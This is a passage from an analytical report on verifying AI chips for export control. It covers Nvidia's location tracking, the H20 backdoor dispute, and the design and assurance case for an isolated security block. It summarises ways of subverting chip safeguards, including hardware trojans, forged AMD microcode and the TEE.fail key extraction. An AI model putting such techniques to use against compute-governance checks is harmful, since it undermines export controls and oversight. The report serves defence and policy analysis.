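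Other provisions became looser during 2026. The March text required a rule for reporting chips that fail a check, while the June text only allows such a rule. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the main deadline had already grown from 180 days in the 2025 bill to a year, and that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the act passes. Rehman also objects to "periodic" audits, because an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

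### Nvidia's tracking software and the flexHEG proposal

Nvidia has started to track chips before the law requires it. It announced a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool at neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and communication delays. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions an earlier demonstration of delay-based checks with Nvidia's H100 chips.

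Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) found no start date in the announcement. It also cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify a country, but not to distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

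The industry has been more sceptical in public. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking. The two sides disagree about feasibility and cost, and neither has offered to let outsiders check the chip hardware that the tracking relies on.

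A more ambitious 2025 proposal, by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, does address the checking. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would add a separate processor, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, to monitor an AI chip and enforce agreed rules. The design would be open source and the rules updatable, so rival governments could inspect both. Publishing the design would help with the hardest part of a search for trojans, getting a specification and RTL code that several parties have examined, but it would not show that a foundry had built the published design. No chip maker appears to have announced a commercial AI chip with such a processor.

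### The H20 dispute

A 2025 dispute over Nvidia's H20 showed how a lack of evidence can damage trust. Nvidia had made this slower AI chip for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. On 31 July, about two weeks after Nvidia said it expected to resume sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and submit documents. The agency cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips and claimed that American AI experts had described Nvidia's location and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

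Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors giving anyone remote access or control. A few days later, its chief security officer published a longer denial with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." He argued that any built-in kill switch would help hackers. Nvidia did not publish a layout that would let anyone rule out a backdoor, and the Chinese agency published no technical evidence of one.

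The suspicion had some basis, since Foster had told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. Ordinary security features such as keys and signed firmware can support location checks, so a chip may contain most of the necessary parts without having any hidden function. But a buyer cannot confirm from a denial that a chip has no hidden function. Without the layout file, the buyer has no golden reference to compare the chip against, and photographing even one layer of such a large chip could take a microscope years.

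The buyer and its regulator feared the seller and the government that could give the seller orders. The seller had to worry about customers tampering with its chips or copying them, and about outsiders taking over any remote control it built in. The American regulator feared that the buyer might smuggle the chips, and could not rely entirely on a seller that profits from each sale. The table of attackers for a machine-learning design flow would need a separate version for each of these parties.

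Regulators and buyers can also disagree about what a clean chip is. An American regulator might write "must report its location" in the specification, while a Chinese buyer might put "must never report its location" on the list of forbidden behaviours. Inspecting the chip cannot settle this disagreement. If both sides agree to a limited function, such as a signed reply that contains only the server's random number, they at least have one specification to check the chip against.

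### A small security block inside an unchecked chip

One way to make verification manageable is to put the governance functions into a small, separately designed block and verify only that block instead of the whole AI processor. The block's functions are simple enough to specify completely, so formal tools can look for every unexplained register. At the rate of the 2023 inspections, photographing the cells in one square millimetre of a 28-nanometre chip takes about a day and a half. Experienced engineers could write and lay out the block with established tools, while models design the rest of the chip. Open designs for such blocks already exist, including OpenTitan, a security chip whose RTL code is public.

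The opposing view is that the block cannot be independent of a chip it shares so much with:

- **Power.** If thousands of circuits next to the block switch on at once, the supply voltage dips, and the block may misread a bit at the moment it checks a licence. Circuits on the same supply can also sense the block's power consumption and may learn something about its key.
- **Clocks.** The logically equivalent trojans of Hu and colleagues become active when a chip runs too fast. An unchecked circuit that controls the block's clock could create exactly that condition.
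- **Memory.** The block may approve a program in shared memory, and the main processor may then alter the program before running it.
- **Packaging.** A block on a separate piece of silicon can stay behind in Singapore, answering the server, after somebody has moved the AI processor elsewhere.

Designers can answer most of these objections by giving the block its own voltage regulator, clock and memory, and by having it reset if the voltage leaves a safe range. This takes extra area and engineering, but the block is tiny compared with an AI processor.

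The connection between the block and the main processor remains a weakness. The block can give reliable evidence about itself, but any information about the processor comes through circuits that nobody has checked. If a trojan in the processor does ten operations and reports one, even a perfect block will store the wrong total. If the block orders a shutdown, it works only if the processor carries it out. A separate block is therefore most useful for location, which needs only the key and assurance that the two parts are together, and least useful for metering, where all the evidence comes from the unchecked processor. For licences, the block could hold something the processor needs to start, such as the key to its encrypted firmware, although a trojan might save a copy the first time the key is used.

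### Firmware flaws and physical tampering

A third view is that trojans are the wrong risk to focus on, because attackers have easier ways to compromise a chip. One is through firmware, the software built into a device, which often controls how the security circuits behave. In early 2025 Google researchers disclosed that several generations of AMD processors would accept forged microcode, because the signature check relied on an unsuitable hash function. The attack required administrator access, which the owner of a smuggled chip would have.

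Owners can also attack the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 and doesn't require altering a chip's transistors. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory, recorded the traffic, and extracted the keys that Intel processors use for attestation. They also showed how an attacker could use those keys to get around the protections of Nvidia's AI chips.

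Smuggling can be even simpler. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that people are smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China. Smugglers have no reason to corrupt a foundry as long as few exported chips have any location check.

For now, firmware flaws and physical tampering are more likely than hardware trojans, so a regulator with a limited budget should spend it first on firmware reviews, tamper-resistant packaging and audits. But trojans could become the more likely attack as those defences improve, and they would be harder to fix. A company can patch most firmware flaws, and opening thousands of servers to tamper with them takes time and leaves marks. A trojan in the masks would affect every chip made from them at once, with no patch available, when a treaty or export regime already depended on those chips.

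### An assurance case for a location-verification block

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use assurance cases to organise this kind of evidence. An assurance case divides a general claim into narrower ones and attaches evidence and remaining doubts to each.

Suppose a regulator wants to claim that whenever the Singapore server accepts a reply within 5 milliseconds, a particular AI processor is within 750 kilometres of it. A small security block with its own key sends the reply. The claims are:

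| Claim | Check that supports it | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The specification contains only the agreed function | Buyer and regulator both read it, with a list of forbidden behaviours | An exception that both overlook |
| The RTL code does this and nothing more | Formal proofs, a search for unexplained registers, a second implementation | A leak through power or timing |
| The layout matches the RTL code | Two vendors' equivalence checkers, comparison with the netlist, a screened cell library | An assumption shared by both checkers, or an analog effect |
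| The foundry built that layout | Microscope images of randomly chosen chips, no look-alike cells | Altered dopants or wiring, or changes in chips outside the sample |
| Only this block has the key | Tests with known keys, witnessed key creation, attempts to extract the key | A copy made at the factory, or a new method of extraction |
| The firmware is the reviewed version and has no exploitable flaw | Independent review, signed updates, reports of the installed version | An undiscovered bug |
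| The rest of the chip cannot disturb the block | Separate power, clock and memory, and deliberate fault tests | A kind of fault that nobody tried |
| The block and the AI processor are together | A cryptographic pairing, a sealed package, visits to the site | A pairing that depends on unchecked circuits in the processor |

Inferring a short distance from a fast reply is the safest part of the argument, because it relies on the speed of light and the server's clock. If the server's operator is honest, neither a trojan nor the chip's owner can make a reply arrive sooner than light could carry it. The main danger is that something other than the intended chip sent the reply, which is why the key and the pairing matter so much.

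Having a model arrange the cells doesn't weaken any of these claims. But if a model wrote the RTL code, people or an unrelated model should write the second implementation.

The regulator can use the table to decide where to spend money. Imagine a 20 per cent chance that the pairing fails and a 2 per cent chance for each of the other seven claims, all independent. The whole argument then holds with a probability of

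0.80 × 0.98^7 ≈ 0.69.

Removing all doubt about the foundry would raise this only to 0.71, whereas reducing the doubt about the pairing to 5 per cent would raise it to 0.82. These figures are invented, and nobody has good ones. Still, an expensive inspection of the silicon adds little if someone can still unsolder the block.

### Comparing ways to reduce the doubt

An older manufacturing process makes the block easier to inspect because the features are larger. On the 90-nanometre chip in the 2023 experiment, the first program found all ten changes. At that chip's density, a block with 200,000 cells would occupy about 0.9 square millimetres and take 15 hours to photograph. But a modern AI processor needs a modern process, so the block has to be a separate piece of silicon. Separating them strengthens the claim about the foundry but weakens the claim that the block and the processor are together,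 which was already the weaker of the two.

Two independent suppliers could each provide a block, but whether this helps depends on which error matters more. Suppose each block has a 5 per cent chance of containing a trojan, with no common cause. If the server requires both signatures, a false location gets through only if both blocks are compromised, a risk of 0.25 per cent. But a trojan in either block could then prevent it from signing and make a legitimate chip look smuggled, a risk of 9.75 per cent. Accepting either signature swaps the two risks, which suits the buyer but not the regulator. With three blocks and a majority vote, both risks fall to about 0.7 per cent. To avoid a common cause, the suppliers would also need different cell libraries and foundries, which are much harder to duplicate than the code.

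Joint inspection by rival states addresses the problem in the H20 dispute more directly. Both governments would approve the block's specification and RTL code and record a hash of its layout file. Each would then choose chips at random from the finished deliveries and inspect them with its own microscope and software, so neither would have to trust the other's result. The company would have to disclose the block's layout, but not the design of the AI processor around it.

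Nuclear arms control is a precedent, since a host and an inspector may both have to trust the same measuring device. Britain and Norway began working together in 2007 on verifying the dismantling of warheads, and developed a device that gives a yes-or-no answer without revealing the secret measurement. With chips, however, a state that finds an exploitable flaw may prefer to keep it secret. The agreement should therefore require each side to deposit its images and findings before seeing the other's. This would leave a record for others to re-examine, though it would not force an inspector to be honest.

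Inspectors can monitor a data centre without relying on its chips by counting them, checking seals, and measuring the building's electricity use and network traffic. If 2 per cent of 10,000 chips are missing, a surprise visit that checks 149 randomly chosen entries in the inventory has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. Measuring electricity is less sensitive, because those 200 missing chips might use 200 kilowatts out of 10 megawatts, which ordinary changes in workload could hide. An undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips, however, would be hard to power in secret. None of these measurements can show what a chip is computing, and they require the owner or its government to let inspectors in.

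Export controls can reasonably rely on surprise audits combined with signed location replies, even if nobody has verified the whole chip. A smuggler would have to defeat both, and a trojan in the chip would not help with the audit. A limit on training runs, however, depends on a count from the unchecked AI processor, and outside measurements are too coarse to correct that count. A government should therefore not yet rely on the chip's own meter for a limit that another state has strong reasons to break.
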